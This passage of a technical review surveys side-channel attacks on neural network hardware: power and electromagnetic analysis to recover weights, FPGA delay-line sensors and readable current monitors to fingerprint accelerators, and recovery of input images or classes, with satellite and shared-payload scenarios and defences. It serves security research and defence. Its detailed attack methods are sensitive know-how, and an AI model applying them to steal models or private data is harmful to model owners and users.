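Depth seems to matter much more than size. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but ResNet-18 has almost twice as many layers, and ten times as many traces were not enough to copy it. Within VGG-11, the attacker needed 500 traces to recover the second layer approximately, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth. Three networks are a small sample for such a rule, particularly as the attack never fully recovered the deepest one. If the number of traces kept rising fourfold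 for every three layers, as it did from 8 to 11 layers, a 21-layer network would need about 2 million. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 used about 2,400 hours of graphics-card time, which cost more than $5,000.

This contradicts *BarraCUDA*, in which Horvath and colleagues expected that attacking more layers would not require more traces, because their method makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs.

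### How rounding hides a weight

AES is easy to attack with perfect measurements because it scrambles its data thoroughly. If a guess at a key byte is off by one, the cipher's lookup table returns an unrelated value, and the predicted leakage soon clearly differs from the measurements. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so a slightly wrong weight gives a slightly wrong total, and rounding can remove even that difference.

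A 16-bit floating-point number keeps 10 binary digits after the point in its mantissa, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size, from about 0.001 between 1 and 2 to about 0.008 between 8 and 16. After every operation, the chip rounds the result to one of these numbers.

Qaiss and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a format that keeps only 3 digits. Its gaps are 0.125 between 1 and 2, 0.25 between 2 and 4, and 0.5 between 4 and 8. To keep the example simple, they drop the extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest number. In each row below, the attacker is trying to distinguish two neighbouring candidates:

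| Calculation | Exact results | Gap at that size | Stored results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input of 1.375 × weight of 1 or 1.125 | 1.375 or 1.546875 | 0.125 | 1.375 or 1.5 |
| Input of 1.375 × weight of 1.5 or 1.625 | 2.0625 or 2.234375 | 0.25 | 2 or 2 |
| Total of 2.25 + product of 1.125 or 1.25 | 3.375 or 3.5 | 0.25 | 3.25 or 3.5 |
| Total of 4.5 + product of 1.125 or 1.25 | 5.625 or 5.75 | 0.5 | 5.5 or 5.5 |

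The candidate weights 1.5 and 1.625 both give products above 2, where the gap between representable numbers is twice as wide, so both leave the same number in the register. The same happens when the running total is 4.5. The study calls this a collision, and no probe can distinguish the two candidates from that register on that input. Real rounding changes which pairs collide, but collisions still occur.

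The attacker can try other inputs, since two weights that collide on one input may give different results on another. On average, the multiplication alone makes a weight collide with its neighbour on about 25% of inputs. The additions cause more collisions, because the running total tends to grow as the chip adds products, and the gaps grow with it. The second weight in a filter collides on about half of all inputs, and weights near the end of a long filter collide on nearly all of them. Once the total is about 4,000 times as large as a product, adding the product no longer changes the total.

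With perfect measurements, a single trace in which the predictions differ is enough to rule out a wrong candidate. But if two candidates produce the same total on 99.99% of inputs, the attacker has to record about 10,000 traces, on average, to get one where the totals differ. Even different totals can have the same number of 1s, and therefore the same Hamming weight. Different totals give the same Hamming distance less often, which helps explain why copying the small classifier took about 5,000 traces with the Hamming distance but 20,000 with the Hamming weight.

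The problem with addition does not affect a neuron's first weight, because there is no earlier total. This is the weight that Fillo and colleagues recovered exactly from real power traces. Their chip also used 32-bit numbers, which have much smaller gaps between them than 16-bit numbers. Their result is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could recover later weights exactly, especially in a 16-bit network.

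### Why deeper layers are harder

Correlation power analysis works only if a weight's inputs vary. A classifier has to give the same answer for thousands of different photographs of ships, so the activations they produce become more alike from layer to layer. Many activations are also zero after a ReLU, and a weight multiplied by zero has no effect on the total.

Choosing inputs carefully can reduce this problem. Attacks on ciphers usually use random inputs, and several attacks on neural networks have done the same. Qaiss and colleagues compared random pixels with several sets of photographs, using 10,000 traces each time. Random pixels caused the most errors in nearly every layer, and the difference grew with depth. In the later layers, photographs that the network classified badly were also less useful than those it classified well.

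The team suggests that natural images keep the deeper activations more varied. This seems plausible because trained filters respond to edges and textures, and one patch of random static has much the same edges and textures as another. An attacker trying to extract a satellite's classifier would therefore do better with satellite images than with random pixels. Public archives contain many satellite images, but perhaps few like those from an unusual or classified sensor.

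Random weights are also a poor test of the attack. When the team drew weights uniformly from −5 to 5, as in *BarraCUDA*, the activations exceeded the largest 16-bit number from the fourth layer onwards. When it used the usual starting values for training, the activations shrank towards zero. In both cases, the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, but it recovered weights from much deeper layers of the trained network.

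Attackers can also take advantage of the way a filter slides across an image, covering one patch, called its receptive field, at a time. The first simulations recorded each weight's leakage at only one fixed patch. In a deep layer, the activations in that patch may be zero for almost every photograph, while those in another patch vary a lot. The team therefore let the attacker use the layers already recovered to calculate the activations in every patch, then choose the patch with the most distinct values for each weight. With this method, 20,000 traces were enough to make an accurate copy of VGG-11, while an attack with fixed patches failed even with 40,000.

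Choosing a patch needs no extra recordings, because a real trace already contains every patch, but the attacker would have to find the right moment in a noisy trace. The method doesn't help with fully connected layers, which use each weight only once per image. If a weight's input in these layers is always zero, the attacker can't recover the weight, but the weight doesn't affect the output either.

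### Why an inexact copy can work

The copy made from 5,000 traces has wrong weights but matches the original's accuracy of 84.45%. Rounding helps the attacker because two neighbouring weights can produce the same total on almost every input, in which case it hardly matters which one the copy uses. When the team changed one weight by the smallest possible step, the running total was identical again within a few additions in more than 80% of cases. A ReLU removes other errors, since a slightly wrong negative total still becomes zero. Convolutions have the opposite effect because each output combines many values, any of which may be wrong.

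A wrong sign does more damage. With 6,000 and 7,000 traces, the attack reversed the signs of an output neuron's weights, so the copy consistently misclassified one type of object and its accuracy dropped. An attacker with a few labelled photographs can notice this and reverse the signs again. In VGG-11 and ResNet-18, the sign ambiguity also affects hidden layers, and the attacker resolves it by checking which sign gives higher correlations in the next layer.

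Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) concluded in an earlier review, *SoK*, that even slight errors could ruin a copied network. They added random noise to the weights of trained networks and measured the loss of accuracy. MobileNet's accuracy stayed above 77.8% only when the altered weights had a correlation of more than 0.9994 with the originals. But the errors in the noise-free attack aren't random, and many affect only a weight's last digits or weights that rarely influence the output. Measurement noise would probably cause more harmful errors, because it can lead the attack to choose a value far from the true weight.

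Approximate copies also help attackers fool the original network. Qaiss and colleagues found that altered images made with the 5,000-trace copy worked about as well as those made with an exact copy, and better than those made with a separately trained network.

Even a partial extraction can be useful to an attacker, who can keep the well-recovered layers and train the rest on labelled images. With more recovered layers, this training needs fewer images and the copy is better for making altered images. The attacker can tell where to stop extracting layers because the best candidate no longer stands out clearly from the others. For a satellite operator whose main investment is a collection of labelled images, partial extraction is a more realistic loss than the theft of every weight.

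### What happens with realistic noise

Noise makes even an approximate copy much harder to obtain. The team added random noise to the simulated traces of the small classifier, using a fixed patch for each weight. When the noise had a standard deviation of 4 bits, the attacker needed about 200,000 traces for a working copy. This rose to about 400,000 traces at 8 bits, and even 800,000 were not enough at 16 bits.

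The noise in *BarraCUDA* was apparently far greater. It can't be calculated directly from the paper's files, so Qaiss and colleagues tried different noise levels until their simulation recovered about as many weights as the original experiment. The closest match came with a standard deviation of 850 bits. By comparison, an update that changes the bits of a 16-bit total at random flips 8 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 2.

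A further test applied this noise to a trained EfficientNet-B0 and gave the attacker natural images and a choice of patches, but not the earlier weights. With 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered 33.9% of the 864 weights in the first layer and 1.74% of the 288 in the second. The simulation with random weights and known earlier values had recovered 86% and 76%. The attack did little better on the small classifier, recovering 38.3% of its first layer.

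These percentages count only exact matches, so some of the other weights may be close enough to use. However, the team expects a full extraction to fail even at noise levels well below 850. A partial extraction is also much less useful if it recovers only a damaged first layer. In image networks, that layer often contains general-purpose edge and colour filters, which the attacker could probably take from a public model.

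### Networks that use whole numbers

Qaiss and colleagues tested only 16-bit floating-point networks, because large mainstream models tend to use that format. They acknowledge that networks with integer arithmetic may be easier to extract. This gap is important for onboard computing because many edge chips, including the Edge TPU, run networks with 8-bit weights. Horvath and colleagues also used 8-bit weights on the Jetson Orin Nano.

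Adding whole numbers is exact as long as the register is large enough. Adding 15 to 1,000,000 gives 1,000,015, whereas a 16-bit floating-point format can't represent a number that large. Two neighbouring whole-number weights therefore always produce different totals unless the input is zero. Each weight also has only 256 candidates. Binary networks are easier still to recover because each weight has only two candidates. Horváth and colleagues list attacks that recovered between 99.99% and 100% of these networks' weights.

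Data in deep layers would still be repetitive if the network used whole numbers, and could become more so, because an 8-bit activation has at most 256 values. On the Orin Nano, the attacker would also have to separate the four products that each instruction adds. Nobody has repeated the full simulation for an 8-bit network, so it is unclear how quickly the number of traces needed would grow with depth.

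### Reading whether each ReLU is active

An attacker can calculate a network's weights without testing candidate values. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) use electromagnetic traces only to learn whether a neuron's total is positive or negative, and so whether its ReLU is active. They then calculate the weights from the inputs at which the total crosses zero and the ReLU changes state. Maji and colleagues had used the same zero crossings in their timing attack, but in the 2024 attack the ReLU always takes the same time.

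Coqueret and colleagues attacked a Cortex-M7 microcontroller that used 32-bit floating-point numbers and ran software from the chip's maker, STMicroelectronics. The software's ReLU works like the protected one that Maji and colleagues proposed, which leaked through power draw. Coqueret and colleagues recorded 10,000 traces and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two groups by similarity, which requires no second device for profiling. They identified a neuron's group correctly 85.9% of the time from a single trace and 99.9% of the time by majority vote among 13 traces.

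To find a crossing, the attacker starts with two inputs that put the neuron in different states. The attacker tests the point halfway between them, keeps the half that contains the change and repeats the process about 40 times. At the crossing, the total is almost exactly zero, which gives one equation:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = 0

Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1, and the attacker finds crossings at inputs (1, 3) and (2, 5). Dividing the equation by the first weight leaves two unknowns, r = w₂/w₁ and s = b/w₁:

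1 + 3r + s = 0

2 + 5r + s = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 1 + 2r = 0, so r = −0.5 and s = 0.5, which are the correct ratios. The attacker still doesn't know the true scale of the weights, but the next layer can absorb this unknown positive factor, as in the timing attack.

The traces show when two neurons are in the same state, but not whether that state is on or off. The attacker therefore guesses once for the whole layer and checks whether the next layer's equations fit. Some neurons almost never change state. If a neuron is always off, the copy can output zero for it. If it is always on, its ReLU has no effect, so the attacker can recover its weights as part of the next layer's equations.

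Coqueret and colleagues extracted a shortened version of the image classifier MobileNet, with 5,234 parameters, and a fully connected network with 1.7 million. The copies gave the same answer as the originals on 88.4% and 93.2% of test images, respectively. Most of the disagreement came from the last layer, which has no ReLU and therefore no crossings, so the team had to train it on the original network's answers. When they attached the true last layer to the recovered MobileNet layers, agreement rose to 99.56%.

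However, the full extractions assumed that every reading of a ReLU was correct. They needed about 400,000 queries for the small network and 67 million for the large one. At 13 traces per reading, that would require about 5 million and 870 million traces. At 100 traces per second, the larger attack would take about 100 days. Some readings would still be wrong. Each crossing depends on about 40 readings, so even at 99.9% accuracy, roughly 4% of crossings would be in the wrong place. One misplaced crossing can distort a neuron's weights. The team suggests solving the equations on different subsets to find the misplaced crossings, but hasn't tested this.

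This attack also becomes less accurate with depth. In MobileNet, the largest error in a weight grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer. With 64-bit numbers, the error stayed below 0.00003, so higher precision helps the attacker, and rounding in a 16-bit or 8-bit network could seriously hinder the attack. Coqueret and colleagues did not test whole-number networks. The method also requires a separate reading for each neuron, which is practical on a microcontroller that computes neurons one after another. Coqueret and colleagues leave extending it to graphics processors, TPUs and FPGAs, which compute many neurons at once, to future work.

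## Measuring from inside: FPGAs and shared power supplies

Most of the attacks that recovered weights needed a probe or a resistor on the board, which nobody can add to a satellite after launch. But on an FPGA, an attacker who controls part of the configurable logic can build a voltage sensor out of it and measure the other circuits on the same chip. On some boards, an ordinary program can also read current monitors that the manufacturer installed.

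### Building a voltage sensor from logic

The circuits on an FPGA share a power delivery network, whose wiring has some resistance R and inductance L. When one circuit draws more current I, the voltage across the chip dips by about

V_drop = IR + L × ΔI/Δt

Because of the second term, a sudden change in current causes an extra, brief dip in voltage. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so the dip also delays signals in neighbouring circuits. A circuit that measures its own delay therefore picks up its neighbours' activity, even without a data connection between them.

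The usual design is a delay-line sensor. A clock signal enters a chain of logic elements, and on every tick a row of registers records how far the signal has travelled. Suppose the signal normally passes 500 elements in one tick, and the registers cover the last 128 elements of a 564-element chain. The first 64 registers then contain 1s and the rest contain 0s. If the voltage falls by 1%, the signal travels about 1% more slowly and passes 495 elements, so the count of 1s drops from 64 to 59. The attacker records a series of these counts and uses it as a power trace.

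Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, describes two alternatives to the delay line. A ring oscillator is a loop of logic that keeps switching between 0 and 1 at a speed that depends on the voltage. It samples more slowly than a delay line and is easier to detect. A routing delay sensor uses the FPGA's ordinary wiring instead of a regular chain of elements, which makes it harder to recognise.

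A sensor's position also affects its readings. In *Logical Maneuvers*, Khojasteh Dana, Khalaj Monfared and Tajik (2025) placed two delay-line sensors on an FPGA running a small processor. Readings from the sensor beside the processor's arithmetic unit varied slightly as the unit worked, while those from the more distant sensor were steadier.

### Recovering an accelerator's configuration

Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, used a delay-line sensor to find out how a neural network accelerator was configured. The accelerator came from FINN, an open-source tool by the FPGA maker Xilinx that turns a trained network into a circuit. It was a dataflow accelerator, in which each layer has its own hardware and all the layers work at once on different data.

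The designer chooses how many neurons each layer computes in parallel and how many bits represent each number. An attacker trying to recover the weights must know both to predict the leakage. The number of bits also determines how many candidate values each weight has, 16 for 4 bits and 64 for 6 bits.

The target was a five-layer digit classifier on a Zynq 7020, a chip that combines two Arm processor cores with an FPGA. The attack had four steps:

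1. The team built eight versions of the accelerator, with a parallelism of 1, 2, 4 or 8 and a precision of 4 or 6 bits. They recorded 800 traces of each.
2. They discarded the start of each trace, when the layers are still filling with data, because a remote attacker would be unlikely to catch that moment. They kept about 129,000 samples, or 1.3 milliseconds.
3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of samples that vary most between traces, to reduce each trace to 40 numbers.
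4. They trained two random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on an answer. One identified the parallelism and the other the precision. They used 5,120 traces for training and 1,280 for testing.

From a single trace, the attack identified the parallelism with 99.7% accuracy and the precision with 93.7%. Random guesses would be right 25% and 50% of the time, respectively. Averaging four traces raised the accuracy across both settings to 99.96%. Processing took about 0.42 seconds for one trace and 0.79 seconds for four. An older method, which calculates hundreds of statistics for each trace, took almost two minutes and was slightly less accurate.

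Attackers usually average traces of the same input, but these traces came from different random images. Averaging still helped because each trace contains a repeating pattern whose frequency depends on the parallelism, not on the image, and the differences between images partly cancelled out.

Lomet and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the network, the tool that built the accelerator and all the possible settings. Their sensor ran in step with the accelerator's clock, and recording began when the accelerator started. They describe only one board, so the result doesn't show that a classifier trained on one chip would work on another.

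Meyers tested this on two boards with the same model of chip, training on one and attacking the other. The attack recovered the folding, which is how many neurons take turns on the same piece of hardware, with 98% to 100% accuracy. Knowing the folding also helped reveal the size of each layer. A classifier that ignored it found the correct number of neurons only 44% of the time, but classifiers trained separately for each degree of folding were always correct. This makes sense because 64 neurons folded four times and 32 neurons folded twice both use 16 hardware units.

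### When parallel units hide the weights

Neither attack recovered weights, and Meyers concludes that recovering them remains much harder on highly parallel accelerators. The earlier estimate for the Edge TPU assumed that parallel multipliers leak independently, so that an attacker could overcome the extra activity by recording more traces. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (January 2026) studied a design in which the multipliers do not leak independently.

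In this design, each unit multiplies the same input by a different weight and adds the product to its own running total. An input of zero leaves every total unchanged, while a large input may flip many bits in all of them. The units' activity therefore rises and falls together. Collecting more traces does not average out the other units' activity, because it depends on the same inputs the attacker uses to make predictions.

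In noise-free simulations, wrong weight candidates began to correlate better than the correct one at about 15 parallel units. The team then built the design on an FPGA and measured its total power draw with a resistor and an oscilloscope. With one unit, about 20,000 traces were enough to recover two 8-bit weights together. With eight or more units, the attack failed even with 100,000 traces.

Even with one unit, the correct pair of weights had a correlation of about 0.79, only slightly higher than the best wrong pair's, at about 0.77. The FPGA also ran at only 1 megahertz, because at higher speeds the capacitors on the supply line blur the power draw of successive clock ticks. Measuring the total power of an accelerator at a normal speed would probably be harder.

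The study argues that designs with more than 15 such units don't need masking to protect their weights from attacks on total power draw, but they may need it against a probe that can isolate a few units. This advice depends on the units sharing an input. The Jetson boards in *BarraCUDA* ran at least 128 threads at once and still leaked weights. Many of those threads applied the same weight to different inputs, so their activity was probably closer to independent noise, which the attackers could average out over millions of traces.

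An attacker with an on-chip sensor could use the parallelism to judge whether the weights are worth trying to recover. The January study did not test on-chip sensors, so it doesn't show whether a sensor placed beside a particular unit would work better than a measurement of the whole chip.

### Reading the board's own current monitors

An attacker may not need to put a circuit on the FPGA. In *AmpereBleed*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues used the INA226, a current monitor that manufacturers fit to many boards to track power use. It calculates the current in a supply line from the voltage across a small resistor. On the boards they studied, which combine Arm processors with FPGAs, any program can read these measurements from a Linux file without administrator rights.

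The target was a Xilinx ZCU102 board with 18 of these monitors. It ran 39 image-recognition networks on the DPU, a commercial accelerator whose design files Xilinx encrypts. While each network ran for five seconds, a program on one of the Arm cores recorded the readings. Zhang and colleagues trained random forests on labelled recordings and tested how often they identified the correct network:

| Reading | Accuracy after 1 second | Accuracy after 3 seconds |
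|---|---|---|
| FPGA current | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| FPGA power | 92.9% | 98.9% |
| Memory current | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Processor current, full-power section | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| Processor current, low-power section | 42.9% | 54.8% |
| FPGA voltage | 8.0% | 11.6% |

A random guess would be right 2.6% of the time.

The voltage readings revealed little because the board has a stabiliser that keeps the FPGA's supply between 0.825 and 0.876 volts. The stabiliser also makes on-chip voltage sensors less effective. But power is voltage times current, so when the FPGA uses more power at a constant voltage, the current rises. At 0.85 volts, an increase from 1.7 to 2.55 watts raises the current from 2 to 3 amps. The monitor measures current in steps of 1 milliamp, so it registers this change as 1,000 steps. It measures voltage in steps of 1.25 millivolts, which allows only about 40 readings in the permitted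 range.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by filling the FPGA with 160,000 small circuits that waste power and switching them on a thousand at a time. Each group raised the current reading by about 40 steps and the power reading by one or two, while the voltage reading barely changed.

The monitors are far too slow for the weight-recovery attacks described earlier. By default, they update every 35 milliseconds, or about once every 10 million cycles of the FPGA's 300-megahertz clock. The attack recognises a network by its overall pattern of power use and can only match it to one of the 39 networks in its training set. It would reveal that an operator had used a standard architecture such as ResNet-50, but not its weights or the design of a custom network outside that set.

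### Would a flight board have these monitors?

*Enabling DVFS Side-Channel Attacks for Neural Network Fingerprinting in Edge Inference Services* (Malan, Peluso and colleagues, 2023) points out that development kits carry readable current sensors but production boards often don't. This objection applies to AmpereBleed, in which Zhang and colleagues list eight boards with 14 to 22 monitors each. All eight are evaluation boards, priced from $3,234 to $32,394.

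Even without the monitors, software could still read the processor's clock frequency, which Linux raises when the processor is busy and shows to ordinary programs. Malan and colleagues tracked this frequency while sending requests to a network running on the processor, with pauses of 5 to 100 milliseconds between them. A slower network keeps the processor busy for more of the time, so the frequency rises in a different pattern. They used these patterns to identify the correct network out of 12 with 98.7% accuracy on an Arm Cortex-A72 and 92.4% on the Cortex-A57 in an Nvidia Jetson TX2. The attack needs malware on the target and works on networks that run on the processor, not on an FPGA.

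Spacecraft designers have more reason than makers of consumer products to include current monitors, because a board may need them to detect surges from particle strikes, as SC-LEARN does. However, a protection circuit can work without exposing its readings to software, and a spacecraft may let only trusted programs read its housekeeping data. It remains unclear how many flight boards let an ordinary program read a monitor, and how often those readings update.

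### Satellites with several owners

Attackers can use on-chip sensors only if they can load a circuit onto the same FPGA as the target. According to Zhang and colleagues, cloud companies do not yet let several customers share one FPGA, but researchers are designing satellites that would allow this. In *AegisSat*, Li, Novruzov and colleagues (2026) assume that customers rent space on an onboard chip and upload their own circuits or AI models.

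Li and colleagues' prototype divides the FPGA on a ZCU102, the same type of board that Zhang and colleagues attacked, into two customer areas, one of which contains a small neural network accelerator. Li and colleagues list power measurements among the risks of sharing a chip, but did not test whether one area could measure the other's power use. They also survey about 40 studies of AI on similar chips for aerospace uses, four of which used the Zynq 7020, the chip in the FINN experiment. These studies show that the hardware is relevant to space missions, but they don't show that satellites already share it between customers.

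Hosted payloads today share a power supply more often than a chip. In a hosting platform from Space Applications Services (2024), one unit takes in 120-volt power and distributes it to every payload. Khojasteh Dana and colleagues warn that a hostile payload could use shared power lines to disturb its neighbours' computers. They mention commercial products that isolate payloads' power to reduce information leakage, but say it is unclear how well these would stop deliberate disturbances. Their experiments used a laser to imitate radiation damage on an FPGA and did not measure leakage between payloads.

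A rough calculation shows how weak such leakage might be. A Jetson Orin Nano uses about 7 watts more when generating text than when idle. On a 120-volt supply, ignoring losses, this adds about 58 milliamps of current. If two payloads shared wiring with a resistance of 0.1 ohms, the neighbour's supply voltage would drop by about 6 millivolts, or 0.005%. Filters and voltage converters would weaken fast changes further. A payload might be able to tell when its neighbour is busy, but it is much less likely to detect a single weight.

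Some laboratory evidence suggests that a shared power supply can carry information. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 study of covert channels between separate FPGAs through their power supply unit. The sender in a covert channel deliberately varies its activity to transmit a message, and these variations are much easier to detect than an accelerator's accidental leakage.

To use AmpereBleed from a neighbouring payload, an attacker would need current readings from the victim's supply line, because the neighbouring payload's own monitor measures only the current that payload draws. A shared power unit might record those readings for housekeeping, so the satellite's owner should consider who can see that telemetry.

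### Keeping tenants from measuring each other

The simplest defence against AmpereBleed is to let only administrators read the current monitors. Zhang and colleagues warn that this could break legitimate programs that use the readings to detect faults or manage power. It also requires driver or operating system updates, so older devices that don't receive them would remain exposed. Making the readings coarser would probably not be enough. The monitor reports power in steps of 25 milliwatts, equivalent to about 29 milliamps at 0.85 volts, and 98.9% of the networks could still be identified from those readings.

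To stop on-chip sensors, the satellite's operator can check each circuit before loading it. Li and colleagues did this with FPGADefender, which looks for circuits that oscillate by themselves, such as ring oscillators. But Lomet and colleagues note that delay-line sensors, and ordinary arithmetic circuits that an attacker misuses as sensors, are harder to block.

A ban on delay-line sensors could also deprive satellites of a useful warning system. Khojasteh Dana and colleagues adapted a sensor designed for side-channel attacks and used it to detect laser pulses, including pulses too weak to cause an error. They propose placing such sensors across a satellite's processor to warn of radiation or deliberate interference. Their two sensors together needed only 64 of the FPGA's small logic tables. An operator could keep this protection by reserving the sensors for its own trusted circuits and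 preventing customers from reading them.

Researchers have also proposed a separate power delivery network for each user of an FPGA. This would weaken the voltage changes that on-chip sensors rely on, but it wouldn't stop a program from reading a current monitor on the victim's supply. Masking the computation would protect the data even if a sensor kept working, but it would need extra hardware and random numbers.

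For whole payloads, L3Harris' *Hosted Payload Interface Unit (HPIU)* (2019) describes a box that sits between a US government payload and the commercial or government satellite carrying it. The box isolates and filters the power between the "red" side, which handles sensitive unencrypted information, and the "black" side, which doesn't. L3Harris also lists a rating under TEMPEST, the government rules for limiting emissions that carry information. The box weighs 7 kilograms and measures about 28 by 30 by 9 centimetres, so it would not fit in a small CubeSat. The data sheet includes no figure for how much of a payload's power signal gets through the filter.

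## Recovering images and prompts instead of weights

An attacker may want the data that a network processes more than the network itself. A weight stays the same from run to run, so the attacker can vary the inputs and record as many traces as the noise requires. A secret image or prompt may pass through the chip only once, so the attacker has a single trace and can't average the noise away.

However, a single trace can contain many measurements of the same pixel, because the first layer multiplies each pixel by many weights. An attacker who knows those weights can use correlation power analysis to recover the pixel. In the earlier example, the inputs were 1, 3, 5 and 7 and the secret weight was 3. If those four numbers were instead known weights and the secret was a pixel with a brightness of 3, the products would be the same.

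The attacker may know the weights because the model is public. If it isn't, the attacker may need to extract them first. Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* that extracting weights usually requires choosing the inputs, which someone eavesdropping on another person's images can't do. The attacker might get around this by extracting the weights from a second unit, such as a test copy on the ground.

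### Handwritten digits from an FPGA's power draw

In *I Know What You See*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018) recovered MNIST digits from an accelerator on a Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA without knowing the network's weights. They measured the chip's power draw with a resistor and an oscilloscope. The accelerator slid a 3-by-3 filter along the image, moving one pixel on each clock tick. If the pixels under the filter are the same before and after a move, few bits flip and the chip draws little power. MNIST digits have a black background of zero-valued pixels, so low-power ticks mark the background and the remaining ticks reveal the digit's outline.

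This method needs one trace and no profiling. On 500 digits, it correctly sorted 86.2% of pixels into background and digit, and a separate classifier recognised 81.6% of the recovered images. With a 5-by-5 filter, the classifier recognised only 64.6%. The method counts any tick on which the filter touches the digit as part of the digit, so a larger filter makes the strokes look thicker, and a 1 can look like an 8.

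The attacker can recover shades as well as outlines by first running known images on the accelerator. Twelve pixels affect the power on each tick, which allows 256¹² combinations, too many to list. But the first layer applies 64 filters to the same image, so each patch of pixels produces a series of power readings, one per filter. Wei and colleagues stored the readings from nine filters for every patch of 300 known digits. For an unknown digit, they looked up patches with similar readings, then chose the candidates that agreed best on the pixels that neighbouring patches share. The classifier recognised 89.8% of the 200 recovered digits.

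When they averaged all the candidates for each pixel instead, the classifier recognised only 15% of the images. The average pixel error was still small, at 2.98 on a scale of 255, compared with 1.65 for the better method. The errors were mainly at the edges of the strokes, where a reader needs the image to be accurate, so a low pixel error is weak evidence that a recovered image is useful.

The team also tested the methods on a single mammogram, using the templates they had made from digits. The first method showed the shape of the breast, and the second also recovered some of the shading. They expected colour images to require much more profiling data, and they expected the outline method to fail on images with cluttered backgrounds.

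### Exact pixels from a microcontroller

Maji and colleagues also used their timing attack to recover input pixels instead of weights. On the ATmega328P, multiplying one pixel by many weights produces a list of timings that identifies the pixel's mantissa. The exponent leaks through the time the software takes to convert the pixel from an integer to floating point. The software divides the pixel by 128, then doubles the result until it is at least 1. A brightness of 200 needs no doubling, while a brightness of 3 needs six.

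A second method works on programs that divide each pixel by 255 before running the network. The software does this by long division and subtracts only when the next binary digit of the answer is 1. Each subtraction adds an extra peak to the power trace. Both methods exactly recovered the paper's example images, which were a car and a dog from ImageNet, a horse and a ship from CIFAR-10, and a zero from MNIST. The first method is much harder on the Cortex-M0+ and the RISC-V chip, where the conversion takes nearly or exactly the same time for every pixel.

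### Inferring the class without the picture

Class inference identifies an image's category, while reconstruction recovers its pixels, which is much harder. A CIFAR-10 photograph contains 24,576 bits of pixel data, but fewer than four bits are enough to specify which of the dataset's ten classes it belongs to. According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), recovering pixel values by correlation requires knowing the network's architecture and weights. An attacker who trains a classifier directly on traces needs neither and can identify about 88% of MNIST digits.

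Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker often wants only the class the network assigns to an input, since a patient's diagnosis can be more sensitive than the scan. Their attacker knows nothing about the target network's weights, inputs or outputs, but can profile a similar device and place a probe near the target at least once. They attacked a commercial Xilinx accelerator with a confidential design on a ZCU104 FPGA board, and networks running on the processor of a Raspberry Pi 3. On the FPGA board, they held the probe over a capacitor on the back and did not modify the design.

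They recorded one trace per image, about 10,000 per image set, or 13,000 for ImageNet. They trained a small neural network on 90% of the traces and tested it on the rest. Profiling took 2 to 30 hours. Every set had ten classes, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time.

| Device | Target network | Images | Target's own accuracy | Attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCU104 | Fully connected | MNIST | 84.2% | 45.6% |
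| ZCU104 | Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| ZCU104 | LeNet-5 | MNIST | 86.4% | 74.5% |
| ZCU104 | Three-layer convolutional | MNIST | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| ZCU104 | ResNet-18 | MNIST | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| ZCU104 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| ZCU104 | SqueezeNet | ImageNet, ten classes | 58.1% | 64.5% |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 72.4% | 96.3% |

On the Raspberry Pi, the attack identified the image's class from noisy traces 96.3% of the time, which is surprisingly high because LeNet-5 itself was right only 72.4% of the time with the actual photographs. The traces may contain information about the image that LeNet-5 doesn't use. But a gradual change in temperature could produce the same result if images of the same class were run close together, so the figure needs an independent check. A control experiment on the FPGA is more reassuring, because the attack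 stopped working when the team gave the three-layer network random weights. This suggests that the leak comes from the trained network's computation and not from copying the image into the chip.

The attack can also predict the network's output if the attacker labels the profiling traces with the network's outputs. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its predictions were correct 92.7% of the time. In another test, the team removed the probe and set it up again between profiling and attack, and accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 80.0%. They didn't try a second board, and they ran only one network at a time, with the Raspberry Pi's processor slowed to 600 megahertz to suit their oscilloscope.

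A classifier trained on one circuit may be useless on another. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, tested this on the ZCU104 with accelerators from FINN, the tool whose circuits Lomet and colleagues studied. They built the same network in four ways, using different FPGA components for memory and arithmetic. Each classifier identified the correct CIFAR-10 class 35% to 40% of the time on the design it was trained on, but usually only about 10% of the time on the others, which is no better than chance. A separate classifier identified which of the four designs had produced a trace, with 100% accuracy. An attacker could therefore identify the design first and then choose the matching classifier, but only if they had already profiled that design.

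The attack was also less accurate when the accelerator ran more slowly. When the team increased the folding, so that more of the computation ran in sequence on the same hardware, throughput fell from 3,144 images per second to 241, and the attack's accuracy fell from 50.2% to 26.6%.

### How much of a reconstruction was measured

A reconstructed picture can contain details that did not come from the trace, a problem that also affects the Edge TPU reconstructions. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, produced full-size colour photographs using a voltage sensor on the same FPGA as the target. If an accelerator processes the red, green and blue parts of an image together, the attack can recover only a greyscale version from the sensor's readings. A model trained on other photographs then adds plausible colours. The model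 could colour a brown field green, and an analyst could not detect the error from the trace.

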